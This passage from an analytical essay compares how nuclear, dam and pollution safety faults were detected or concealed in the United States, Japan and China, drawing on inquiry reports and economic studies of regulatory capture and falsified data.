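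Other investigations broadly support this account. The NRC commissioned its own inquiry under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, who, like Kemeny, saw management rather than equipment as the main weakness. Part of the second volume of Rogovin and Frampton's *Three Mile Island* covers how the NRC had licensed and regulated plants before the accident. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reviewed eight investigative reports and noted that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

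That last point limits what better filing could have achieved. The NRC's advisory committee had reviewed the event reports for 1976 to 1978 by September 1979, so reading through them was feasible. But before the accident, NRC engineers believed that the equipment would handle any serious failure and that operators could only help. A reader with those beliefs could have read every report and still classed Davis-Besse as a faulty valve. After 1979, the NRC and the industry set up bodies to analyse operating experience. These bodies needed the authority to question assumptions as well as the time to read the reports.

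### Fukushima and the blackout that regulators set aside

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast. The three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but the earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant needed its emergency generators to cool it. The tsunami peaked about 50 minutes after the earthquake. *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* (Suzuki, 2026) describes how the water poured over the sea wall and flooded the underground switchboard and an emergency generator.

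Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, including their batteries. Unit 3's batteries lasted until early on 13 March. Engineers call the loss of alternating current from both the grid and a plant's own generators a station blackout. Workers had to improvise in the dark, with failed instruments, on ground covered with debris. Fuel damage began in Unit 1 on the evening of 11 March, in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running, which shows that backup power could survive on the same site.

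Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission (NAIIC) under Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate the accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) found that the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. They also knew that a wave higher than the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had estimated could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that TEPCO had prepared no measures to reduce the danger.

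A more detailed warning came in 2008, when TEPCO's engineers estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Their managers regarded the figure as hypothetical and asked the civil engineers' society to study the method. TEPCO reported the estimate to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

NISA had been just as tolerant of delays in earthquake protection. It knew that the older reactors needed strengthening to meet new guidelines, and it told the operators to act "autonomously". TEPCO had done none of the required work on Units 1 to 3 by the time of the accident.

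The regulators' handling of station blackouts is harder to excuse. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* quotes NAIIC's finding that regulators told operators they did not need to consider a station blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. The regulators then asked the operators to write a report explaining why this was unnecessary. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get the evidence after NISA failed to respond to several requests.

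In *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late*, Yasuhiko Miyasaka, a former employee of Japan's atomic energy research institute, asks why the blackout rules took so long and why the earthquake rules did not adequately reflect warnings that experts had already given. Japan had the relevant knowledge, so a lack of research does not explain the delay.

NAIIC also criticised the regulators for failing to pass on ideas from abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required American plants to prepare to cool their fuel even if a fire or explosion destroyed large parts of the site. Some of these preparations would also help after a flood. NISA knew of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had adopted them.

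TEPCO resisted safety measures partly because of public pressure. According to NAIIC, the company opposed new safety rules because they might interrupt plant operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. TEPCO's internal reform group made a similar admission in October 2012, acknowledging that managers had feared extra protection against severe accidents would encourage the anti-nuclear movement, add to the risk of litigation and lead to demands that plants close until the work was complete. This admission is better evidence of motive than an outsider's accusation because a company gains nothing by making it.

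### Collusion, poor preparation or national culture?

NAIIC concluded that the Fukushima accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture. NISA was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Regulators asked operators about their intentions before introducing a rule, so operators could weaken it before the public knew about it and could object. TEPCO also had a history of falsifying inspection records, so outsiders had reason to doubt what it disclosed.

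The Cabinet had set up a separate inquiry in May 2011, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, whose final report mainly criticized poor preparation. According to the committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, TEPCO and NISA had not prepared adequately for a tsunami, a severe accident or a large disaster that damaged many things at once, and they had no plan for a broken containment vessel that released large amounts of radioactive material. The committee also faulted TEPCO's handling of the emergency at the plant. It examined the regulators and TEPCO's competence under separate headings in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), but it did not make collusion the root of the disaster.

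The two explanations suggest different remedies. Better hazard studies and emergency drills might be enough if officials failed to imagine a disaster on this scale, but new studies would probably be ignored too if officials understood the danger and helped the company avoid dealing with it. The request for a report justifying the decision on blackouts favours NAIIC's explanation. But it does not rule out the committee's, because people who believe that a disaster is very unlikely may see little harm in helping a company avoid an expensive rule. *Lessons From Fukushima*, which compares four Japanese investigations, treats the causes of the accident separately from the response to it. This is useful because mistakes during the emergency reveal little about whether anyone had concealed the danger beforehand.

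Kurokawa offered a third explanation in his message at the front of NAIIC's English summary. He called the accident "Made in Japan" and traced it to obedience, reluctance to question authority, group loyalty and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. Scientific American called the message "curiously abstract". If anyone in Japan would have done the same, nobody in particular is responsible, but the report itself criticises specific organisations for specific decisions. It also attributes the accident to the way institutions worked, which a government can change much more easily than a national character.

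The evidence for a uniquely Japanese cause is weak. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which also had Japanese managers, was closer to the centre of the earthquake, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely. After the Three Mile Island accident, American witnesses kept using the word "mindset", which Kurokawa also chose. The Kemeny Commission described how years without an injury to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe enough into a conviction. Soviet officials had similarly persuaded themselves that the conditions for a dangerous shutdown would never arise. Culture inside the industry mattered in all three countries, so this explanation is not specific to Japan.

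### Unread reports and unwelcome admissions

The operators at Three Mile Island were ready to act on a warning. They had no reason to want to damage their own reactor, and a clear instruction would have cost the utility almost nothing. The main failure was in analysis and communication, so a team assigned to read event reports and write to every plant was a sensible remedy. At Fukushima, TEPCO already had the warning and did not want to act on it, so such a team would only have sent it another one.

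The contrast is not complete, because Babcock & Wilcox did not tell its customers about the stuck valves, and an American industry group had delayed a requirement for better instruments. The Kemeny Commission also found evidence that emergency planning had a low priority at the NRC partly because officials wanted to avoid raising public concern about nuclear safety. In 1979 none of the communities within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan. Fear of alarming the public had therefore weakened safety measures in the United States too, though it does not seem to explain why the warnings about the relief valve were missed.

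Publicity can discourage managers from fixing faults, as well as silence staff. TEPCO's managers knew about the fault at Fukushima and were afraid of what people would conclude if they fixed it. A new sea wall would be visible from the road, and opponents of the plant, or a lawyer representing local residents in court, could ask whether the plant had been safe without it. In the simple model, publicity makes correction slightly more likely, but at Fukushima the prospect of publicity seems to have made it less likely.

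The public's reaction was only part of the problem. Admitting that a plant needed more protection was so damaging because the industry and its regulators had promised that the plants were already safe. If they had said from the start that some risk remained and that improvements were routine, a new wall would have looked less like an admission that the plant was unsafe. A firm order from an independent regulator would also have helped, because when every operator has to install the same protection, no company has to explain why its plant in particular needed it.

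Japan has since become much more open. Its new regulator holds its discussions with operators in public, and one defender of this practice was confident that it would stop operators from saying "anything peculiar". But International House of Japan's *Conclusion* (2026), the closing chapter of a second independent investigation into the accident, argues that operators can hardly ask for a revised or more efficient rule in front of an audience that does not trust them, so they accept whatever the regulator demands, like pupils doing homework. This is the chapter's judgement, which it does not support with measurements, and operators who ask for easier rules do not always deserve sympathy. But if they also hesitate to say that a rule misses the real danger, a public meeting could leave the regulator less well informed than a private one with a published record.

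### What the inquiries found that inspectors had not

Shortly before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's principal inspector for Unit 2 completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. After the accident, the Kemeny Commission investigated for six months. It took more than 150 formal depositions, heard sworn testimony in public, and collected enough documents to fill about 300 feet of shelves. Its 12 members included a sociologist, a trade union president and a resident of the town nearest the plant, who had less reason than nuclear engineers to share the industry's assumptions.

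The commission mainly discovered connections between facts that different people already knew. Managers at Babcock & Wilcox had the engineer's memorandum, NRC staff had the inspector's complaint, and the Tennessee Valley Authority had its own analysis. No ordinary inspection covered the manufacturer, the regulator and the utility together, and the NRC was unlikely to investigate how it handled its own records. The commission could question all of them about one incident and trace each warning to where it stopped being passed on.

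Its account held up in a later lawsuit. General Public Utilities, the parent company of Metropolitan Edison, sued Babcock & Wilcox over the accident. The NRC reviewed the trial record and found nothing that significantly changed its understanding of what had happened. The NRC had its own reputation to consider, but the two companies, which had money at stake and reason to blame each other, had apparently produced no important new facts.

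NAIIC worked on a larger scale. It interviewed 1,167 people over more than 900 hours and broadcast all but the first of its 19 meetings live on the internet. The broadcasts made it difficult for officials to dismiss the findings, but publicity alone would not have produced the most damaging evidence. That evidence, the exchanges about station blackouts, was in government files, and the commission obtained it because the Diet had given it the power to demand documents.

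Both inquiries also had the advantage of hindsight. An NRC analyst in 1978 had to sort through event reports, many of them about problems that would never cause an accident. Kemeny's staff could start from the stuck valve and look for earlier warnings about it. Their success does not prove that a competent analyst would have picked out Davis-Besse in advance. The commission did not try to count the equally urgent warnings that no accident followed, so nobody can say how unusual the Davis-Besse memorandum looked when it arrived.

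### How much is hindsight?

The Kemeny Commission wrote that an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". This claim is more reasonable about the industry than about that particular night in March 1979, for which it is plainly hindsight. Relief valves kept sticking, other operators had already made the same mistake, and the instruments and training that misled them had not improved. The Davis-Besse memorandum is especially strong evidence because it predicted what would happen at full power before it happened.

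The commission had less support for suggesting that the company could have prevented the accident by heeding the engineer's warning. Metropolitan Edison already had a written procedure that required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe below the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. The temperature had been well above that for weeks, and the operators had left the backup valve open. People who had stopped noticing one instruction might not have followed another, particularly with 100 alarms going off. Still, an instruction about when to leave the emergency pumps running would have addressed the decision they got wrong, even if they never worked out where the water was going. It would probably have improved their chances of avoiding the accident.

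The commission looked closely at only one plant, and it said that its criticism of the wider industry held only to the extent that the organisations it had investigated were typical. It did not compare Metropolitan Edison with a well-run utility that had received the same poor information, so it could not show how much difference better management would have made.

NAIIC's claim that the accident "could and should have been foreseen" needs similar care. The Diet had told the commission to treat earthquakes and tsunamis as unpredictable but unavoidable. Nobody could have predicted the date of the tsunami, and the 2006 discussions showed what a high wave would do but not how likely one was. But an operator can put a generator out of the water's reach without knowing when a flood will come.

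Japan's Supreme Court took a more forgiving view than NAIIC. In June 2022 it ruled that the state did not owe evacuees compensation for its failure to order protection. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the earlier estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was much larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight buildings. The court was deciding legal liability, not what a careful operator would have done as a matter of engineering, but the majority's reasoning weakens the claim that acting on the warning would certainly have saved the reactors.

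The evidence about station blackouts does not depend on the size of the tsunami. Regulators who ask a company to write the justification for a decision they have already made have given up checking it, whether or not a tsunami follows. It was likewise a failing that an NRC inspector spent five months looking for someone to listen, regardless of any accident. The regulators could have found both failings in their own files without an accident.

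## Faults brought to light by hearings, opponents and whistleblowers

In the five cases below, someone exposed a dangerous fault before it caused an accident. Opponents and public hearings played a part in some, but someone working in the industry had usually noticed the fault first. Outsiders mostly helped by getting the fault examined by people with less interest in dismissing it.

### Bodega Head

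In 1958 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) announced a power station on Bodega Head, a granite headland about 50 miles north of San Francisco, and in 1961 it confirmed that the plant would be nuclear. The site was about 1,000 feet from the San Andreas fault zone, where the ground near Bodega Bay had shifted about 16 feet in the 1906 earthquake. According to Sonoma Magazine, Joel Hedgpeth, who ran a nearby marine research station, was already asking about earthquakes in 1958. PG&E's own consultants expected at least one major earthquake near the site within a century. The main dispute was whether the ground under the reactor itself could break.

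The opponents had few formal rights at first. *Battle for Bodega Bay* (Wellock, 1992) recounts that county supervisors approved the site without a public hearing after meeting PG&E in private. Letters from the public later persuaded the state utilities commission to hold more hearings. Anyone in the audience could cross-examine a witness there, according to Bay Nature's *The Ballad of Bodega Head*. The opponents were also lucky that a PG&E secretary gave David Pesonen, who soon led the campaign, a file of the company's letters to local officials.

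Pierre Saint-Amand, a geophysicist at a Navy test station, offered to help after hearing about the plant on the radio. In April 1963 he and Doris Sloan, a local campaigner, walked onto the site through an open, unguarded gate. In *Geologic and Seismologic Study of Bodega Head*, Saint-Amand described a large fault in the reactor excavation, with bands of crushed rock two metres wide. He thought this fault alone was reason enough to reject the site.

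Government geologists had much better access. At the request of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and with PG&E's cooperation, they mapped the walls of the reactor shaft during the digging, before workers covered them. Schlocker and Bonilla (1963), in *Engineering Geology of the Proposed Nuclear Power Plant Site on Bodega Head*, traced a fault through the granite into the younger sediment above. It had displaced the sediment by up to 14 inches vertically and, by their estimate, about 13 feet sideways. They could not date its last movement, which might have been more than 42,000 years earlier. But they expected a nearby earthquake like that of 1906 to break the bedrock somewhere on the headland. Their fault ran northeast and Saint-Amand's ran northwest, so they had not simply confirmed his discovery.

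Later accounts simplify the story. California Sun says the fault that destroyed San Francisco ran through the pit, which confuses the San Andreas with the smaller faults beside it. Bay Nature says Saint-Amand's report forced the AEC to call in the U.S. Geological Survey, but the Survey began its fieldwork on 10 May 1963 and his published report contains a map from July, though he may have shared his findings earlier. Wellock writes that Stewart Udall, the Interior Secretary, also pressed for a study. A government report in the NRC's files reviews Saint-Amand's work alongside PG&E's documents, which shows that the AEC took his work seriously.

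The government's geologists and surveyors wanted the plant to withstand much worse conditions than PG&E's consultants thought possible. The Atomic Energy Commission's internal staff report *Bodega Head Nuclear Power Plant* (1964) gives both sets of figures, with ground acceleration in g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| | PG&E's consultants | Government surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Ground acceleration | 0.33 g at most | 0.67 g, with peaks up to 1.0 g |
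| Ground movement under the reactor | A few inches | Up to 3 feet |
| Height of a tsunami | 15 feet | 50 feet |

PG&E still didn't think such an earthquake was credible, but it redesigned the plant to survive one. The reactor building would rest on sand, with a three-foot gap around it and flexible pipes connecting it to the other buildings. The AEC's staff thought this was technically feasible, but pointed out that nobody could test the finished structure. They also asked whether a reactor belonged there if a site with fewer earthquakes was available. Later that month the staff publicly advised against the site, although the AEC's outside safety advisers thought the plant could be safe. PG&E abandoned the project on 30 October 1964.

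### The core-cooling hearings

The worst accident the AEC required a reactor to survive was a sudden break in its largest cooling pipe. Emergency pumps were supposed to replace the lost water before the fuel overheated. In 1970 and 1971, government researchers in Idaho tested this on a small, electrically heated model of a core, and the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe. The AEC at first concealed the results, hoping that more research would reverse them. In late 1971 its staff still estimated the chance of serious core damage at one in 100 million per reactor-year.

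Opponents of new plants could take part in licensing hearings as intervenors, outside parties with a formal right to be heard. They raised the cooling problem at one plant after another, so the AEC held a single national hearing on the rules from January 1972 into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, representing a coalition of the intervenors, obtained internal documents and cross-examined the AEC's experts, some of whom admitted that they doubted the calculations behind the AEC's rules.

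The researchers had found the fault, but the hearings made it hard for the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the researchers' doubts private. The final rules lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and required more cautious calculations. Some existing plants needed expensive changes, and Indian Point 1, near New York, closed because it could not reasonably meet the requirements.

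Larger tests later showed that the required calculations overstated how hot the fuel would get, and in 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic ones. The intervenors were right that the AEC had not shown that emergency cooling would work, but that did not mean it would fail.

### The wrong drawing at Diablo Canyon

After giving up Bodega Head, PG&E built two reactors down the coast at Diablo Canyon. In 1971, during construction, oil company geologists found the Hosgri fault about three miles offshore, according to ZNetwork's *Nuclear Faultlines*. The NRC made PG&E check whether the plant could withstand stronger shaking, and opponents argued in hearings for years about how strong the shaking could be. An NRC appeal board upheld the seismic design in June 1981.

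In September the NRC gave Unit 1 a licence for low-power tests, while thousands of protesters blockaded the plant. Within days, a young PG&E engineer noticed a basic mistake in the seismic calculations. The two units were mirror images in places, and engineers had used a drawing of Unit 2 to calculate the stresses on equipment in Unit 1. As a result, some of the pipe supports in Unit 1 were designed for the wrong loads.

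PG&E reported the mistake, and the NRC suspended the licence in November. An independent review found more design errors, and the company modified the plant extensively before the NRC allowed it to run at full power in 1984.

The engineer found the error, which had not come to light in years of hearings, because his job gave him the drawings and calculations. The opponents' experts could use published geology to challenge the size of the assumed earthquake, but they had no practical way to check thousands of engineering drawings. Their pressure may have mattered more after the discovery. Because the plant was already national news, the NRC would have found it difficult to accept a private assurance from PG&E that the rest of the design was sound. There is no way to tell whether it would have ordered such a thorough review without that public attention.

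### TEPCO's falsified inspection records

In 1989, Kei Sugaoka, an inspector for the American manufacturer General Electric, found cracks in a reactor's steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi. The dryer removes water from the steam before it reaches the turbine. He later said that General Electric had edited the cracks out of an inspection video at TEPCO's request. In 2000, after the company laid him off, he wrote to the Japanese ministry that regulated nuclear plants.

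The regulators defeated the purpose of protected reporting. They gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO, the company he had accused, although a new Japanese law was meant to protect whistleblowers. They also let TEPCO investigate itself rather than immediately sending their own inspectors, which left the company in control of the evidence.

The regulators needed two years, and cooperation from General Electric, to establish what had happened. In August 2002 they announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records at three TEPCO plants, some involving cracks in the large steel cylinders around reactor cores. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. Sugaoka's evidence came from his own work inside the plant, but it led to action only after the regulators had another source they could not ignore.

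Japan also changed its rules. It previously had no clear standard for how large a crack an ageing reactor could safely have, so engineers could expect trouble for reporting even a crack they considered harmless. From 2003, operators could assess cracks against a formal standard and keep running reactors with minor ones, so engineers had less to lose by reporting them. Punishing TEPCO's executives alone would have left engineers with much the same reason to hide cracks.

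### Davis-Besse and the delayed inspection

In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the site of the stuck-valve incident in 1977, came close to another serious accident. Early in 2001, inspectors at a different American plant had found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. Cooling water contains boric acid, which can leak through such cracks and corrode the steel lid. In August the NRC publicly asked the operators of similar reactors about their inspections and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

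FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to delay the inspection until a refuelling shutdown planned for spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but accepted an inspection in mid-February instead. The agency's Inspector General later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision.

In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found it was loose. Acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel beside it, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant.

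The NRC had inspectors permanently stationed at the plant. Other signs of corrosion included rust that repeatedly clogged air filters. FirstEnergy had shared a photograph from 2000 showing rust-coloured deposits on the lid with the NRC, but the agency did not act on it. The company had also given the NRC misleading accounts of its past inspections. FirstEnergy replaced the lid, and the plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC fined the company and ordered stricter inspections of reactor lids across the country.

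The rules were public, but outsiders could not see the condition of the lid. An intervenor could have read the NRC's request without learning about the rust. The people with access to the evidence either missed its significance or had reasons to delay the inspection. In this case, private negotiation rather than public pressure weakened a safety measure.

### Did the opponents do more harm than good?

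Critics of anti-nuclear campaigns argue that public pressure rewards attention to the most frightening hazards rather than the most likely ones, adds costs and leads companies to defend themselves. The Bodega Head campaign gives some support to this criticism. Wellock shows that the opponents chose the safety issue partly as a tactic. Pesonen suggested it because he did not think arguments about scenery could beat PG&E. Sloan later said that to rouse people, "you use the most emotional issue you can find." At one protest, campaigners released 1,500 balloons with tags likening them to radioactive particles.

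A more serious worry is that blocking reactors leads to more use of coal. A former president of the Sierra Club, the conservation group that Pesonen had worked for, pointed out that its members had long promoted nuclear power as an alternative to dams. David Brower, its executive director, replied that America should "give coal a good try first." Air pollution from coal has killed far more people than reactor accidents have. A campaign that replaces a reactor with a coal plant may therefore prevent a major accident but cause many deaths from air pollution, which go largely unnoticed.

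The hearings on emergency cooling concentrated on a large pipe break, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak that operators misunderstood. But the AEC had made the large break its standard test before the intervenors arrived. Public criticism also encouraged the AEC to commission the Reactor Safety Study. The pressure therefore directed attention to the wrong accident at first, but later helped produce the research that identified a likelier one.

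Costs rose, but opponents were only partly responsible. By 1976 regulators had required 64 changes to a single reactor, often without knowing how much safer each one made it. Opponents also delayed licences, which is expensive when a company has borrowed money to build a plant. But licensing was already slowing down before the national hearings. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its workload rose by about 600 percent. Manufacturers were selling ever larger reactors, often with a different design for each site, so regulators kept finding new problems.

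In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney attacks nuclear regulation more broadly, quoting the Kemeny Commission's warning that the mass of NRC rules led companies to concentrate on compliance rather than safety. He also believes that the NRC needs the public to fear radiation to justify its existence, and he would replace it with a system in which the people responsible for an accident pay for it. TEPCO's hidden cracks support his point about rules, because engineers had learned to make sure the paperwork showed compliance.

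Davis-Besse weakens the case for Devanney's alternative, because FirstEnergy put off an inspection to avoid an early shutdown even though it stood to lose a great deal of money if the reactor failed. The delay saved little compared with the two years of lost production that followed. Devanney wants managers to be penalized personally for such mistakes. That might have made them more careful, but it would also have given them another reason to hide bad news.

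Supporters of public hearings reply that experts should have to show their reasoning, especially when their conclusions depend partly on values. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* draws on the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who coined the term "trans-science" in 1972 for questions that sound scientific but that science alone cannot answer. The AEC's staff faced such a question at Bodega Head. Engineers could estimate whether a building would survive a three-foot shift in the ground, but they could not decide on technical grounds whether Californians should accept the remaining risk when the plant might be built elsewhere.

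This argument supports disclosing the reasoning more strongly than it supports letting campaigners decide. At Bodega Head, outside criticism helped bring in geologists who did not work for PG&E, and their figures led to a change in the design. In the cooling hearings, cross-examination revealed disagreements that the AEC had kept from the public. The opponents did not have to be right about everything for either of these things to happen. But as The New Atlantis also acknowledges, more research does not necessarily settle a political dispute, because each side can find studies that support its position.

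Keeping quiet to avoid frightening people could also frighten them more. In 1965 the AEC updated a study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that it would kill 45,000 people. The AEC could not convincingly show how unlikely such an accident was, so it did not publish the update. When opponents learned of it years later, they took it as proof that the AEC was lying. Publishing the figure in 1965 would have caused alarm, but it would also have let the AEC explain its assumptions before people stopped trusting it.

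The claim that public pressure harmed safety is too broad for these cases. It fits the exaggerated fears at Bodega Head and some of the costs that followed the cooling hearings. But the errors at Diablo Canyon were real, and at Davis-Besse the NRC needed more pressure to insist on an inspection. Whether the opposition did more harm than good depends largely on how much coal people burned because of it, so it can't be judged from any single plant's history.

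### Challenges that led nowhere

These cases are all well known because the challengers turned out to be at least partly right. Judging how useful outside challenges are would require a list of all such challenges, including the mistaken and forgotten ones, showing what each one cost and whether later evidence supported it.

A less successful dissent also came from Diablo Canyon, where Michael Peck was the NRC's lead inspector for five years. After geologists discovered another fault in 2008, 650 yards from the reactors, Peck questioned whether the plant met its earthquake requirements. According to ZNetwork, the public learned of his 42-page report because the Associated Press obtained it. The NRC rejected his argument and the plant kept running. The absence of an accident since then does not show whether the NRC's technical judgement was sound.

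Even at Bodega Head, nobody knows whether the redesigned plant would have survived an earthquake like that of 1906, because PG&E never built the reactor and no such earthquake has struck the headland since.

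## Comparisons across political systems

Companies and regulators in the United States and Japan overlooked or hid dangerous faults even though both countries had a free press, independent courts and elections. Democracies may still find faults sooner than dictatorships, because an official who conceals one risks exposure by journalists, a lawsuit from the victims and defeat at the next election. The best-known argument of this kind is about famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. He also noted that censorship can mislead the government that imposes it. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and at one point the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it had.

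The counter-claim is that a strong central authority corrects a known fault faster because no court, legislature or local campaign can delay the correction. In China, for example, the central government closed thousands of small, dangerous coal mines in the 2000s, over the objections of local officials who profited from them. The official number of coal mine deaths fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 931 in 2014.

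Both claims could be true, because a dictatorship might be worse at learning about faults but better at fixing the ones it learns about. But its ability to act quickly doesn't help if lower-level officials keep the ruler from hearing about a fault, which they often have good reason to do.

### Why a dictator might tolerate a free press

In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin built a mathematical model of a dictator who depends on officials to carry out policy but cannot see how well they do it. Officials work harder if they expect the dictator to hear about bad results. A secret service could watch them, but its agents might make a deal with the officials and report that all is well. Independent newspapers are harder to buy off, but citizens read them too and may decide to overthrow a government that performs badly.

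The trade-off can be reduced to a single inequality, much simpler than the original model. Let g be what the dictator gains from better-behaved officials, p the added chance of losing power because of a free press, and R the value of staying in power. Press freedom is worth allowing when:

g > p × R

Suppose g is 8, p is 0.05 and R is 100. The expected loss from a free press, pR, is 5, which is less than g, so the dictator allows it. If an oil discovery doubles R to 200, the expected loss rises to 10, which is more than g, and the dictator censors the press. Oil also makes competent officials less important, because the money keeps coming in even if officials govern badly.

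Egorov and his colleagues tested this prediction by following countries over time. They found that the media were less free where there was more oil, especially in non-democracies. This supports the link between oil and censorship, but it does not show that dictatorships with freer media found more faults.

A dictator can try to learn about local problems without risking unrest by letting journalists criticise local officials but not national leaders. Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) models a government that permits some investigative reporting and tightens control when discontent is widespread. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before Chinese censors could remove them, then checked which ones were deleted.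 Censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that might lead to protests.

If these accounts are right, newspapers may well report a cracked boiler at a local factory but are much less likely to report a fault in a national project that the leadership has publicly praised, such as a reactor, a large dam or a high-speed railway.

### False figures from Chinese officials

In 2004 China's central government began setting each province "death ceilings", yearly limits on deaths from several kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared reported deaths with the ceilings. Officials cannot control accidents precisely enough to stop at a chosen number, so if a province's ceiling is 100, honest totals of 101 or 102 should be about as common as 98 or 99. In every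 category, however, far fewer reported totals fell just above the ceiling than just below it, which suggests that officials were underreporting deaths to stay within the limit.

The ceilings may have saved lives too. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also tied the careers of municipal officials to safety. Some of that difference could be better concealment by officials who now had more to lose, and reported deaths alone cannot distinguish concealment from safer workplaces. The same doubt applies to the national figures for coal mines, though hiding a few deaths near a ceiling would not account for a fall of 87 percent.

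The bunching is evidence about reporting, not engineering faults. An earlier study by the same economists, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015), comes closer to measuring actual safety. It found that worker death rates at Chinese companies with a former senior official among their executives were two to three times those at other companies. In years without a fatal accident, inspectors reported fewer major violations at the connected companies, but in years with one the difference disappeared. After fatal accidents, connected companies also lost value on the stock market and their well-connected executives tended to leave. These findings suggest that political connections kept inspectors away before a fatal accident but did not protect companies after one.

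Concealment is easier to test for in air pollution data because other instruments can check what officials report. For years, Chinese cities measured their own air and won credit for "blue-sky days", when pollution stayed below a set level. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) examined daily figures from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half the cities had reported suspicious figures for PM10 (small airborne particles) near the cut-off. These figures tended to appear on days when they were hardest to spot.

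The central government then installed automatic monitors that sent their readings directly to Beijing. Cities switched on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this to compare readings just before and just after each switch. They made 654 separate comparisons and found that reported PM10 jumped by 35 percent and stayed higher. The air could not have become that much dirtier overnight, so the earlier readings must have been too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the false readings had kept people from protecting themselves.

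Automation did not stop the cheating permanently. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into them. In 2016 the central government took the monitors away from the cities and had six private companies run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities responded by buying more from the companies that monitored them. The chance that a city gave its monitoring company a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

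After cities signed these contracts, the monitors showed cleaner air but satellites did not. Environmental officials also took less action against polluting companies within 15 kilometres of a monitor. Fisman and colleagues estimate very roughly that collusion in these cities cancelled 65 to 130 percent of any improvement from the reform. It is hard to know how the readings would have changed without the contracts, but it is also hard to find an innocent explanation for why the monitors and satellites disagreed.

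The Chinese pollution studies weaken the case for central authority, because Beijing had all the power it needed to act on pollution and still could not get reliable figures from its own officials. However, none of the studies concerns an engineering fault or compares China with a democracy, and private companies in democracies have also cheated on pollution tests. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by testing the cars on ordinary roads and publishing the results.

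### Banqiao and thirty years of secrecy

Banqiao Dam, in the Chinese province of Henan, developed cracks soon after it was completed in 1952. *The Forgotten Legacy of the Banqiao Dam Collapse*, in The Economic Observer, reports that engineers strengthened it to Soviet specifications that the water ministry later admitted were wrong for the region. After this work, people called it the "Iron Dam". It gave way soon after 1 a.m. on 8 August 1975, when a typhoon had stalled over the region. About 60 other dams failed in the same storm.

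Chen Xing, a government hydrologist, had warned that Henan was building too many dams and that officials were cutting safety margins. His superiors labelled him a "right-wing opportunist" and removed him from his job. The Economic Observer reports that he recommended 12 sluice gates for Banqiao and that the builders installed five, but other accounts place this dispute at another dam, Suya Lake. Banqiao did have only five gates, and silt partly blocked them when the storm arrived.

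More gates might not have saved the dam. Its designers had planned for a flood expected once in a thousand years, and this one was larger. Early in the storm, the operators also had orders to keep the gates partly closed to limit flooding downstream. By the time they opened them fully, the telephone lines were down and the water was rising faster than it could escape. Chen's dismissal suggests that officials punished a specialist for raising a safety concern, but it is weaker evidence that his advice would have prevented the disaster.

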